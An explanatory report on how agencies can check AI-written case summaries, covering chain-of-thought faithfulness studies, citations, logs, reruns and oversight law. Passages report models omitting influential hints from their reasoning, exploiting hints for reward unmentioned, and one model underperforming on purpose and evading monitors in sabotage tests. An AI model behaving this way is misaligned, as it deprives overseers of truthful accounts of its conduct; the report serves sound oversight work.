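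In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to models trained to reason at length. They gave a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint in the prompt that pointed to a particular option. If the model switched to that option, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. They used six kinds of hint, with questions from MMLU and GPQA, two standard tests of academic knowledge.

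According to Young's account of their results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so the detail in an explanation was not evidence that it was true. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates slightly at first, but the gains soon levelled off. In a separate experiment, models learned during training to exploit hints for reward, but their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

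Given these figures, a part of the prompt that the chain of thought does not mention may still have determined the answer. The test is weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers planted the hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) addresses this limitation by using standard questions without hints. It tests for inconsistencies, such as a model giving the same yes-or-no answer to two contradictory questions and justifying each answer with a different argument. It concludes that models trained to think at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

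Government prompts also often contain remarks that could act as hints. An interviewing officer may have noted that the claimant seemed evasive, or the caseworker may ask, "This looks like a refusal, doesn't it?" If either remark influenced the output, the model's stated reasoning might still cite only the transcript, and a reviewer could not tell from that reasoning that the remark had played a part.

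### Findings on newer models

The 2025 figures come from two models that their developers have since replaced, and newer results are more mixed. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models from nine families, with 498 questions and six types of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in about 70% of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not acknowledge hints noticeably more often than smaller ones.

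The 70% figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 25% and 39%. Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure for the same model. He suggests that his hints were more explicit and therefore easier to mention, that the vendor may have updated the model, and that his definition of acknowledgment was broader. The grading method also mattered. The overall rate was 69.7% when one language model graded the reasoning, and 82.6% when a combination of keyword rules and three other models did. The precise percentages therefore mean little outside the study that produced them. The large differences between models under the same test are more informative, because they show that an agency cannot assume a good result for one model applies to another.

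How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged hints about an illicitly obtained answer key 79.4% of the time, but hints about an expert's supposed opinion only 53.9% of the time. The figure fell to 35.5% when the hint was that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation. This is a problem for casework, where prompts will often include an official's opinion or an earlier draft but are unlikely to include such an answer key.

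Young found an even wider gap between the reasoning and the final answer. A keyword search detected an acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the answers that followed. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, which seems too strong, because the search was crude and an answer to a multiple-choice question is often too short to mention the hint. Still, officials mostly see the answer, and a summary or draft letter may leave out an influence that the reasoning behind it mentioned.

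Another way to test a chain of thought is to remove parts of it and check whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes an experiment that did this with 16 leading models, removing one sentence at a time. For most general-purpose models, the answer changed less than 18% of the time, and the paper calls their reasoning "decorative". Models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, depended more on the written steps. The tasks were judging whether a short review was positive and solving school mathematics problems. A capable model may not need written steps to classify a review, so the result is less damning than "decorative" suggests. It does show that written reasoning can accompany an answer without having produced it.

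*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways in which a chain of thought can mislead its reader. The model may have fixed its answer first and then written a justification. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, while a reader can learn little about that computation from the words. Or it may hide information in the choice and order of words that look ordinary to a person. Planted hints help detect the first problem, but not the other two. Researchers look for those by altering or paraphrasing the reasoning and checking whether the model does worse.

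An agency that wanted such results for the model it uses would have trouble finding them. Davies and Bearman audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish, and found that none of them reports a set of tests that covers all three problems. Anthropic and OpenAI report some measurements of faithfulness but define and test it differently, and Google DeepMind does not report such measurements systematically in its safety reports. Few outsiders can run the missing tests, because developers restrict access to the raw chain of thought. Developers have some good reasons for this, since competitors could train their own models on the text and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Davies and Bearman want developers to give access to qualified outsiders, including governments. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has already received raw chains of thought from several developers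 for a pilot assessment. But a body that assesses the risks of a new model has a much stronger claim to this access than a benefits office dealing with one disputed letter.

The newest models may also be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone who reads its chain of thought is less able to detect misbehaviour. In OpenAI's tests, Astra had more control over what appeared in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. It could deliberately underperform in a test without being detected, and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage.

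These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, and nobody gives a casework tool such instructions. OpenAI also found that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, and saw no evidence of hidden messages in its reasoning. So the results do not show that Astra would misstate why it summarised a transcript in a certain way. But they weaken the hope that the problem will disappear as models improve. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

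Astra can also do more tasks without writing out its reasoning. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's technical documentation, which describes the range of tasks it can complete with no chain of thought as "greatly expanded". They report that Google DeepMind also found its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, although its reasoning remained legible and informative. If a model can do a task without written reasoning, any reasoning it does write is a less reliable guide to how it did the task.

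### When stated reasoning is useful evidence

A model's explanations can still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that tests with planted hints are designed to find only failures, so they miss what explanations get right. They propose judging an explanation's faithfulness by how much it helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

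In one of their examples, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then sees a patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age, and has to guess the first model's answer. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If age was decisive and the explanation mentions age, the second guess should be better. The score, which they call normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

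Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations reduced a predictor's errors by 11% to 37%. Raising accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, reduces errors by a third. A model's own explanations also helped more than those other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were more capable. This suggests that a model has some information about its own workings that an outsider lacks, which seems to conflict with the addition example. Both can be true, since a model may describe the factors that mattered reasonably well while getting the steps of the calculation wrong.

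For an agency, the factors usually matter most. The datasets covered employees who might resign and people whose income the model had to estimate, and such data resemble the facts of a simple administrative case. If length of residence keeps appearing in the explanations from a tool that sorts applications, that is a fair sign that it affects the results, and the agency can test this by changing only that fact.

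But a gain of a third leaves two-thirds of the predictor's mistakes uncorrected. Mayne and colleagues also found that between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor guessed wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue towards four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle that it should not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. An official who read only the first explanation would have found it principled and consistent. The study's cases were also short descriptions with yes-or-no answers, which are very different from a page of prose about a 50-page transcript.

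Explanations are therefore better evidence of how a tool behaves across many cases than of why it wrote a particular sentence. What an explanation includes is also more informative than what it omits. If a chain of thought contains the line "the officer thinks this should be a refusal, so I will emphasise the inconsistencies", the agency should investigate, even though the line might not accurately describe the computation. If the officer's opinion never appears in the reasoning, the agency has learned little, because the models Young tested left out a decisive hint in about three cases out of ten.

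How much a model's written reasoning can be trusted also depends on the difficulty of the task. When a model can solve a problem only by writing out the steps, as may be the case for a complicated calculation of benefit entitlement, its answer depends at least partly on those steps, and a reader has a better chance of spotting what went wrong. A model can summarise an interview without writing any reasoning first, so the reasoning that accompanies a summary deserves less trust.

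In the asylum case, the tool's reasoning might include a remark about combining the two detentions to save space. That would give the caseworker a good reason to open the transcript, where page 31 would show the number of detentions whether or not the remark was true. But if the model passed over the threat to the brother, its reasoning may well not mention the threat either, and the caseworker would have no more reason to look for it than the summary gave her.

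## What can be shown instead: sources, records and repeated runs

An agency that cannot explain why the model wrote "once" can still produce evidence about the summary. It can link each sentence to a passage in the transcript, keep records of how the summary was produced, and run the tool again to see what changes. Most of this evidence is more useful for finding errors, such as the wrong number of detentions, than omissions, such as the missing threat to the brother.

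### Citations

Many tools that answer from documents cite a source for each statement. A summarising tool can do the same with page numbers, although the one in the Home Office's asylum pilot did not. A page number lets a caseworker check a sentence in seconds instead of searching through 50 pages. She still has to open the page, because in many tools the model generates the number along with the rest of the text, so it could be wrong.

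Some claims cannot be supported by a single page. "Police detained her once" implies that there were no other detentions, and only the whole transcript could support that. The same goes for "she reported no threats to her family" and "her account was consistent". A refusal can easily rest on claims like these, and citing a page number that looks correct beside them is misleading.

Even a citation that supports its sentence may not show what the model used. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement. To be faithful as well, it must meet three conditions:

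1. The document was among those the model retrieved.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document had a causal effect on the statement.

A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from its training, then cite a page from its search results because the page gives the same answer. The citation is correct but unfaithful, and the reader can't tell, because the text would look the same if the model had used the page. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. Some tools always do it, because they write the answer first and then look for documents that match.

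To test for it, they used Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer with citations, and real users' questions that Wikipedia can answer. They collected the model's answers, took a short phrase from each, such as "Emperor penguin", and pasted it onto the end of another document, where it had no factual context. Then they asked the question again with the altered document in the prompt. The model repeated the original statement in 63% to 70% of cases. When it did, how often it cited the altered document depended on what that document was:

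| Document with the pasted phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 55% |
| One the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |

The paper's abstract overstates the result when it says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That figure applies to documents with planted text, and the rate for ordinary citations could be much lower. A planted phrase in a document on the right subject might also mislead a model that had relied on its documents. Still, the experiment suggests that Command R+ chose citations partly by matching words. The experiment covers only that model, from 2024, and Wallat and colleagues call for tests on others.

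Correct citations matter most in a case summary. If page 9 supports a sentence, the caseworker has what she needs. A policy tool's answers should also be faithful, meaning that they actually come from the cited source. If the guidance gives claimants 28 days to reply, the tool may answer "28 days" and cite the right paragraph but have taken the figure from its training data. Nobody will notice until the department shortens the period to 21 days and the tool still answers 28, perhaps citing the new guidance. An agency can test for this in advance by changing the number in a copy of the guidance and checking whether the answer changes.

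### Why no citation reveals an omission

Citations link what the summary says to the transcript, so they could all be perfect even if the summary left out the threat to the brother. Wallat and colleagues list comprehensiveness among the qualities of good citations, but they mean that the citations cover the key points of the answer, which doesn't show whether the answer omits key points from the source.

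Software could also highlight every passage that the summary does not cite. But if the transcript has 600 paragraphs and the summary cites 25 of them, the software will highlight the other 575. The model was right to leave out nearly all of those, and the caseworker would have to read almost the whole transcript to find the one that matters. The agency could shorten the job by having someone search every transcript for a checklist of topics, such as detentions, injuries and threats to relatives, but this would find only the kinds of omission on the list.

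### What a usable log contains

Logs record how a text was produced, which citations for its claims do not show. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, argue that agencies should write logging into their contracts, because otherwise the vendor decides how the system behaves. The logs would cover inputs, outputs and rationales, model versions and settings, and which person or component did what. The contracts would also cover approval of model updates and notice to users when the system's behaviour changes. The proposal is conceptual, and they leave testing to later work.

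One of their examples is a clause that requires the system to log every AI recommendation and the final decision. In the asylum case, that would miss the source of the error, because the summary recommended nothing. A more useful entry for the summary might look like this (the details are invented, like the case):

| Field | Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The 50-page transcript, with a code that would change if anyone altered the file | The tool received pages 31 and 38 |
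| Full prompt | Standing instructions, version 7, with a one-page limit; no remarks from the caseworker | The length limit applied, and no opinion from the caseworker influenced the text |
| Model version | The exact dated version | Which model to test |
| Settings | Temperature 0, maximum 700 tokens | How to repeat the run |
| Retrieved passages | None, as the whole transcript was in the prompt | A failed search did not cause the error |
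| Raw output | The complete summary, including "Police detained her once" | The error was in the model's text |
| Human edits | None | The caseworker used the text unchanged |
| Time spent | Summary open for six minutes, transcript pages 1 to 12 for four | She did not open page 31 in the system |

With this entry, the claimant's lawyer can rule out an incomplete transcript, a failed search and a careless edit. The remaining explanation is that the model made the mistake despite having the full transcript, and that the caseworker probably did not check. The policy tool needs a separate entry, which would show that she asked about a single detention and that the search worked as intended.

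The time spent is weak evidence, because a caseworker can read a printed copy or leave page 31 open during lunch. If managers judged staff by these figures, some staff would learn to leave pages open.

The product name is not enough to identify the model. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that cloud providers may change the model behind an unchanged name without telling customers. OpenAI gives developers a "system fingerprint", a code that helps them notice such changes. An agency should store this code with each output. The log will also contain the woman's whole interview, so it needs the same protection as her case file. The agency has to keep the log at least until her last chance to appeal has passed.

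### Arguments that software can check

Some researchers want software to check the links and reasons before a decision goes out. Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, proposes storing a decision as a network of claims instead of a page of prose. A language model drafts the claims, and a conventional program with fixed rules accepts or rejects them. It checks that:

- every claim links to evidence, or carries a label as an assumption that a person must approve
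- the evidence comes from an authorised source
- all required steps are present
- no two claims directly contradict each other
- the record identifies the model version, prompt version, retrieved documents and human edits.

If a draft fails, the program lists the problems, and the model or a person revises it.

Moghaddam's statement that unsupported claims cannot enter the record seems too strong, because the rules require a link to evidence but do not test whether the evidence supports the claim. "Police detained her once", with a link to page 9, would pass. The rule against contradictions would not block it either, since that rule compares claims with each other, and the draft contains no claim from page 31.

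The rule about required steps is more promising. If the agency required every asylum summary to cover threats to relatives, the program would reject a draft that did not mention them. The model might then add the threat to the brother, or it might write "no threats reported" and link to a page where the woman talks about her family. Moghaddam offers a design and worked examples but no trial with real cases.

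Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, check the legal reasoning instead. They built a system for CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme, which works in three steps:

1. A language model translates the eligibility rules into formal logic, and each rule keeps a reference to its source.
2. The model translates the agency's explanation into the same form, and the system adds the facts of the case.
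3. A solver, which is a program that tests whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, compares the explanation and outcome with the rules. If they conflict, it identifies the provisions involved.

In one case, a county stopped a man's benefits because his monthly income of $2,678.41 was over the limit. The solver found the explanation consistent with the law. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but left the explanation the same, the solver reported a conflict and named the income rule.

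They did the same with 50 decisions from appeal hearings, and the system distinguished sound explanations from unsound ones about 98% of the time. It was worse at finding the provision at issue. Its scores ranged from 0.51 for income cases to 0.83 for citizenship cases, on a scale from 0 to 1 where both missed and wrongly named provisions lower the score.

This was an easy test, because "your income is too high, so you qualify" is an obvious contradiction. A real notice is more likely to apply the wrong limit or miss an exception. In the man's case, the solver used a limit of $2,082, which applies to a category of households with looser rules, while the county used the ordinary limit of $1,354. His income exceeded both, so the result was the same. But a person with $1,700 a month would be over the county's limit and under the solver's.

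The refusal letter in the asylum case would probably pass this kind of check, because the solver has to take the facts as given. "Well-founded fear" is also much harder to turn into logic than an income limit, and Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla accept that formal rules cannot fully capture standards that call for judgement. They have tested the system only outside agencies' daily work.

### Why the same input can give different text

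An agency with a complete log might expect to reproduce the summary exactly, at least at a temperature of 0, which removes the random draw. Even specialists assume this. *LLMbench* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing repeated outputs, calls temperature 0 "deterministic", meaning that the same input always gives the same result.

Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines showed in September 2025 that a model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of 0. According to Nowrin's slides about their work, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, they gave a large open-weight model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged.

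The differences arise in four steps:

1. Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰, the 0.1 disappears in the rounding, and subtracting 10²⁰ leaves 0. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself first and then adds 0.1, the answer is 0.1.
2. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds the numbers for each request.
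3. The scores for the next token therefore depend very slightly on how many other people are using the service.
4. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one has the higher score, and the rest of the text may then follow a different course.

Programmers had long blamed the unpredictable timing of parallel calculations when a model gave different outputs for the same prompt, even with random sampling turned off. Willison (2025), a blogger who had believed this himself, quotes a Thinking Machines post that identifies variation in server load as the primary reason.

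In the worked example with scores of 2 for "once" and 1 for "twice", the gap is far too large for rounding to reverse, so a run that reached that point at a temperature of 0 would repeat the mistake. But rounding could reverse a near tie earlier in the summary and lead to a different sentence, such as "Police detained her twice, first after a demonstration".

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often a model's output changes between runs. When the researchers repeated prompts exactly at a temperature of 0, the number of distinct texts was about 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for a small Llama model. With slight changes to the input, the figures rose to 57% and 27%. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. These figures count any difference in wording, so they are weak evidence of how often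 a fact changed.

An agency that runs the model itself can reproduce its outputs exactly. Thinking Machines rewrote the model's calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The rewritten calculations are slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its own version, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines' original. Commercial services do not guarantee identical outputs even at a temperature of 0, according to *Belief-State Engine* (2026).

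### What repeated runs can show

Reruns are useful even when they don't reproduce the original, because variation between them can show which details need checking. Suppose the agency runs the transcript through the model 50 times at a temperature of 1, and the number of detentions is given as "once" in 33 summaries, "twice" in 12 and "repeatedly" in 5. The caseworker then has a reason to check the number. If all 50 summaries had "once", the reruns alone would not show whether it was correct, because a model can be consistently wrong. But if the agency found by other means that "once" was wrong, it would know that the error was systematic and would probably affect similar files.

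Unlike citations, reruns can also expose an omission. If each run has a 20% chance of mentioning the threat to the brother, the chance that at least one of ten summaries mentions it is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A caseworker who compared the ten would then see the threat even if most of them left it out. But if the chance per run is 1%, the chance that any of the ten mentions it is less than 10%. The calculation also assumes that the runs vary independently, so it doesn't hold at a temperature of 0, where most of them may share an omission.

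To learn what influences the output, the agency has to change one detail in the input and compare the results. It could move the second detention from page 31 to page 10, or delete the interviewing officer's remark that the claimant seemed evasive. One run of each version is not enough, because the text might have changed anyway. If the second detention appears in 12 of 50 summaries when it is on page 31 and in 45 of 50 when it is on page 10, that is strong evidence that its position matters. A rise from 12 to 16 could easily be chance.

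A result like that gives the lawyer evidence of a general fault, since a tool that overlooks events late in a transcript has probably done so to other claimants. But it cannot prove why the model wrote "once" in this particular summary. Something else might have caused it that day, and moving a passage also changes the text around it, so position may not be the only difference.

### When the vendor retires the model

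Reruns require the model that wrote the text, which can be retired before an appeal is decided. Under Microsoft's retirement schedule for the OpenAI models it sells through Azure, its cloud service, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o is due to be retired on 1 October 2026 and replaced by GPT-5.1, although dates can vary by region and type of service. The April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 is due to be retired on 14 October 2026, after only 18 months.

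Azure Government, the separate service for US public bodies, has its own retirement timetable. Microsoft lists 1 October 2026 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and suggests moving to GPT-4.1, which is due to retire in October 2027. Officials who used ChatGPT directly lost the model sooner, because OpenAI set 3 April 2026 as the last day for GPT-4o on its remaining business and education plans.

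What happens when a model is retired depends on the contract. According to Private DevOps, a commercial site, Azure upgrades some customers automatically, while for others the retired model returns an error. An automatic upgrade is more likely to mislead the people involved in an appeal, because the tool keeps its name and appearance while a rerun tests a different model. Under Microsoft's 2025 guidance, retirement notices went to people with certain roles on the customer's cloud account, such as owner or reader. These are likely to be IT staff, so the team that handles appeals may not hear about the change in time.

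Suppose the agency refused the woman's claim in June 2026 using GPT-4o, and her appeal is heard the following spring. Her lawyer can still use the transcript to prove that the summary was wrong, and the log to show how the caseworker used it. But if she asks whether the tool tends to miss events mentioned in answers about something else, the agency can no longer find out. Testing GPT-5.1 would not settle this, because models can behave quite differently on the same task.

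The agency could have run the tests while the model was available and kept the results for a fixed set of sample transcripts and for any file where an appeal was likely. With an open-weight model, it could also run the tests later, because it could store the weights and the software that runs them for as long as appeals remain possible.

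## What makes human oversight qualified

Page references, logs and repeated runs can help someone find a mistake in a summary, but a person still has to look for it, recognise it and act on it. A reviewer is qualified to oversee an output if she:

1. knows the subject and the ways the tool typically fails
2. has the source material behind the output
3. has enough time to compare the two
4. has the authority to reject the output, and will not suffer for using it
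5. knows which parts of the work came from AI.

Official rules mention some of these conditions, but none of the main rules states all five. Oversight can fail when any one of them is missing.

### How oversight fails when one condition is missing

A competent overseer needs to know both the subject and how models fail. Suppose a caseworker with twenty years' experience of refugee law has the transcript, time to check it and a manager who welcomes corrections, and knows that a model wrote the summary. But she has never learned how models fail. She expects a poor summary to read poorly, as a tired colleague's would, so she checks only the two awkward sentences and finds that both are right. She doesn't check "Police detained her once" because it reads well. A data scientist would know that fluent sentences can be false and that summaries leave things out. But he might not see why the threat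 to the claimant's brother matters, because he doesn't know that harm to relatives can be evidence of a risk to the claimant.

An agency can withhold the source material without meaning to. Suppose its case system sends only the letter and the summary to the senior colleague who signs off the refusal. She can check that the letter applies the law correctly and follows from the summary, and she would notice if the summary contradicted itself. But however skilled she is and however long she spends, she can't find out that police detained the woman again the next spring, because only the transcript contains that fact.

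A reviewer who reads 250 words a minute needs about 100 minutes to read the transcript, which has about 25,000 words. If the agency allows 30 minutes for the check, even an expert with every other advantage will only reach page 15. She will confirm the detention on page 9 but run out of time before page 31. A caseworker with six such files a day would need about ten hours just to read them.

A reviewer may also find the error and still let it through. Suppose a caseworker reads the whole transcript and spots the threat to the brother. She can accept the summary with one click. To reject it, she has to fill in a form, get a supervisor's approval and miss her weekly target, and managers question staff who reject more than a few. She is formally allowed to reject summaries, but she will probably do so only when she is certain that an error will change the result. The Information Commissioner's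 Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wanted reviewers to be confident that they would face no penalty for overriding a system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019).

The fifth condition matters most when several people handle a file. Suppose the senior colleague now has the transcript and meets the other conditions. The letter is labelled "drafted with AI", so she knows that the agency used AI. But she doesn't know that AI also wrote the summary, which has no label, and she assumes that the interviewing officer wrote it. She therefore checks the letter against what she takes to be a reliable human account. The two agree because the letter was based on the summary, so she sees no reason to open the transcript.

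Meeting all five conditions gives a reviewer a real chance to correct errors but doesn't guarantee that she will try. Experiments show that even diligent reviewers miss many errors.

### In the loop, on the loop and after the decision

When the reviewer takes part also matters. One way the common arrangements differ is in what happens if she does nothing.

With a human in the loop, nothing happens. The refusal letter stays in the system until the caseworker approves it.

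With a human on the loop, the output takes effect unless somebody stops it. An agency might let a tool sort incoming applications into urgent and routine while a supervisor watches the overall figures and can switch it off. She may notice that the share of urgent cases has halved since Monday, but she is unlikely to notice that the tool has wrongly marked one woman's application as routine. The UK Government (2025) accepts a version of this arrangement for chatbots in its *Artificial Intelligence Playbook*, because nobody can review each answer before the user sees it. It asks departments to test the product fully before launch, check it regularly and let users report problems, with each report prompting a human review.

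An appeal comes after the decision. The claimant can find errors that officials miss, but only if she sees the summary in time to contest it. If she doesn't appeal, the decision stands without review.

Rubber-stamping looks like a human in the loop from outside because somebody approves each output. The ICO found a good deal of it among employers that use automated recruitment tools. Its *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who can see every candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. She is trained to review all the scores, but in practice she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

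An agency can't settle whether its oversight is meaningful by looking at the process as a whole, because candidates marked green may have had a genuine review even if others did not. Most of the employers said that their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence the ICO saw indicated that the tools were making them in practice. Managers with many applications tended to neglect those with low scores. Hiring differs from casework, but the pressure is similar, and a caseworker with a long queue could easily do the same with files that a tool has marked "refuse".

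### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act mainly concerns the design of high-risk systems. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the developer to supply a system that enables reviewers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and detect unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output
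- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

The clause on automation bias applies in particular to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, which describes casework tools well. But the developer only has to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of this bias. An on-screen warning might meet that requirement, and reviewers who are aware of the bias can still fail to resist it.

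The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the agency that uses the system to give oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An agency could reasonably read "support" to include time, but the article doesn't mention it. Neither article requires the reviewer to have the case file.

Article 26 also leaves the agency free to organise its own resources. This is reasonable because a two-page benefit form needs much less checking than an asylum interview, and no single checking time would suit both. But it means that the agency, which bought the tool to save time, decides how long each check takes.

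The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

The AI Omnibus postponed the oversight duties for casework tools, along with other duties, until December 2027, and until later for some systems already in use.

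### What UK law and guidance require

UK data protection law does not generally require a person to review a decision. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, the organisation must tell them about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In many cases, an agency can therefore choose whether to provide human review before the decision or after it.

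An asylum agency has less choice, because claims usually involve sensitive data such as a person's religion or political opinions. The Act permits solely automated decisions based on such data only in limited circumstances, for example with the claimant's explicit consent, or where the law authorises the decision and there is a substantial public interest. If a court found that a caseworker's involvement was not meaningful, the agency might have decided the claim unlawfully.

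The Act does not define "meaningful". A minister can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on whether particular kinds of case count as meaningful. The test is easier for the intelligence services, whose decisions are not classed as "entirely automated" if the process includes an opportunity for a person to accept, reject or influence them.

For everyone else, the regulator has tried to fill the gap. The draft guidance in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM means automated decision-making) says that a reviewer should:

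- assess the decision at a point when she can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should review every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The organisation should also record how the reviewer was involved. Under the draft, the review must come before the decision takes effect, but the criteria don't specify how long the reviewer should have.

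The new rules on automated decisions have applied since 5 February 2026, but the guidance is less settled. The consultation on the draft guidance closed in May, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the ICO planned to publish the final version in summer 2026. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is not due to take effect before 2027.

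The Playbook is guidance for government departments, not legislation. Under its fourth principle, departments should have "meaningful human control" over AI, and people should validate any high-risk decision that AI has influenced. This covers the asylum case, since the summary influenced the refusal, but the principle doesn't specify what validation involves. Under the ninth principle, teams and decision-makers should acquire the necessary skills.

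### What US and Canadian policy requires

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how US federal agencies are run, sets minimum practices for their use of "high-impact" AI. A use of AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Under this definition, a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the requirements just by adding a reviewer.

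Mondaq's *Watch what the federal government does, not what it says* lists the seven minimum practices. They include sufficient training and assessment for the people who operate the tool and those who use its output, and human oversight, intervention and accountability in proportion to the risks. They also include continuous monitoring with periodic human review, which is closer to a human on the loop. The list does not mention source material or time.

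The memorandum has stronger consequences than most guidance. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document that they follow the practices, and they must stop using any high-impact tool that doesn't comply. Pilots are exempt if they are small, short and approved by the agency's chief AI officer.

Canada's Directive bases its human oversight requirements on the impact of a system's decisions. It sorts systems into four levels, from those whose decisions have little or no impact (level I) to those whose decisions often have irreversible effects (level IV). In the 2023 text, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat allows decisions at levels I and II without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points during the process, and a person must make the final decision.

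Training requirements also increase with the level. Level I has none, and level II requires only that staff have documentation about the system. Level III adds training courses, and level IV requires recurring courses and a way to verify that staff have completed them. The training is meant to equip employees to "review, explain and oversee" the system, which is a demanding aim, but a department can satisfy the requirement by showing that everyone attended.

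Canada's guide on generative AI, which applies alongside the Directive, is more helpful on the fifth condition. It tells officials to learn to spot weaknesses in the outputs and to identify content they have produced with generative AI. If the caseworker followed that advice, the summary would carry a label and her senior colleague would not mistake it for the interviewing officer's work.

| Rule or guidance | Competence | Source material | Time | Authority to reject | Knowledge of where AI was used |
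|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Not named | Perhaps, as "support" | Yes | Assumed |
| UK Act, as the ICO's draft reads it | Yes | "Relevant data and factors" | Not named | Yes | Assumed |
| UK AI Playbook, Principles 4 and 9 | Yes | Not named | Not named | In part, as "control" | Assumed |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes | Not named | Not named | In part, as "intervention" | Assumed |
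| Canada's Directive (2023 text) and generative AI guide | Yes | Not named | Not named | At levels III and IV | Yes, in the guide |

"Assumed" means that the rule is written as if the reviewer already knows she is overseeing AI. That is reasonable for the person who runs the tool, but less so for a colleague who later sees only its output. The entries for competence are a little generous, because the rules cover understanding of the system in some detail but mostly take the reviewer's knowledge of refugee law or benefits for granted.

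The lack of a time requirement is the most serious gap, because agencies have a direct financial reason to keep checks short. An expert given 30 minutes for a 100-minute task could meet every requirement in the table without reaching page 31.

### Whether any rule asks for proof

None of these rules requires an agency to prove that its reviewers detect errors. The US requirement to assess the people who use a tool's output comes closest, because an assessment could include a test with known mistakes, but an agency could also satisfy it with a quiz about AI in general. Canada's check at level IV shows who took a course, and the record in the ICO's draft would show that a reviewer took part. The testing that the Playbook calls for covers the product but not the people who check it.

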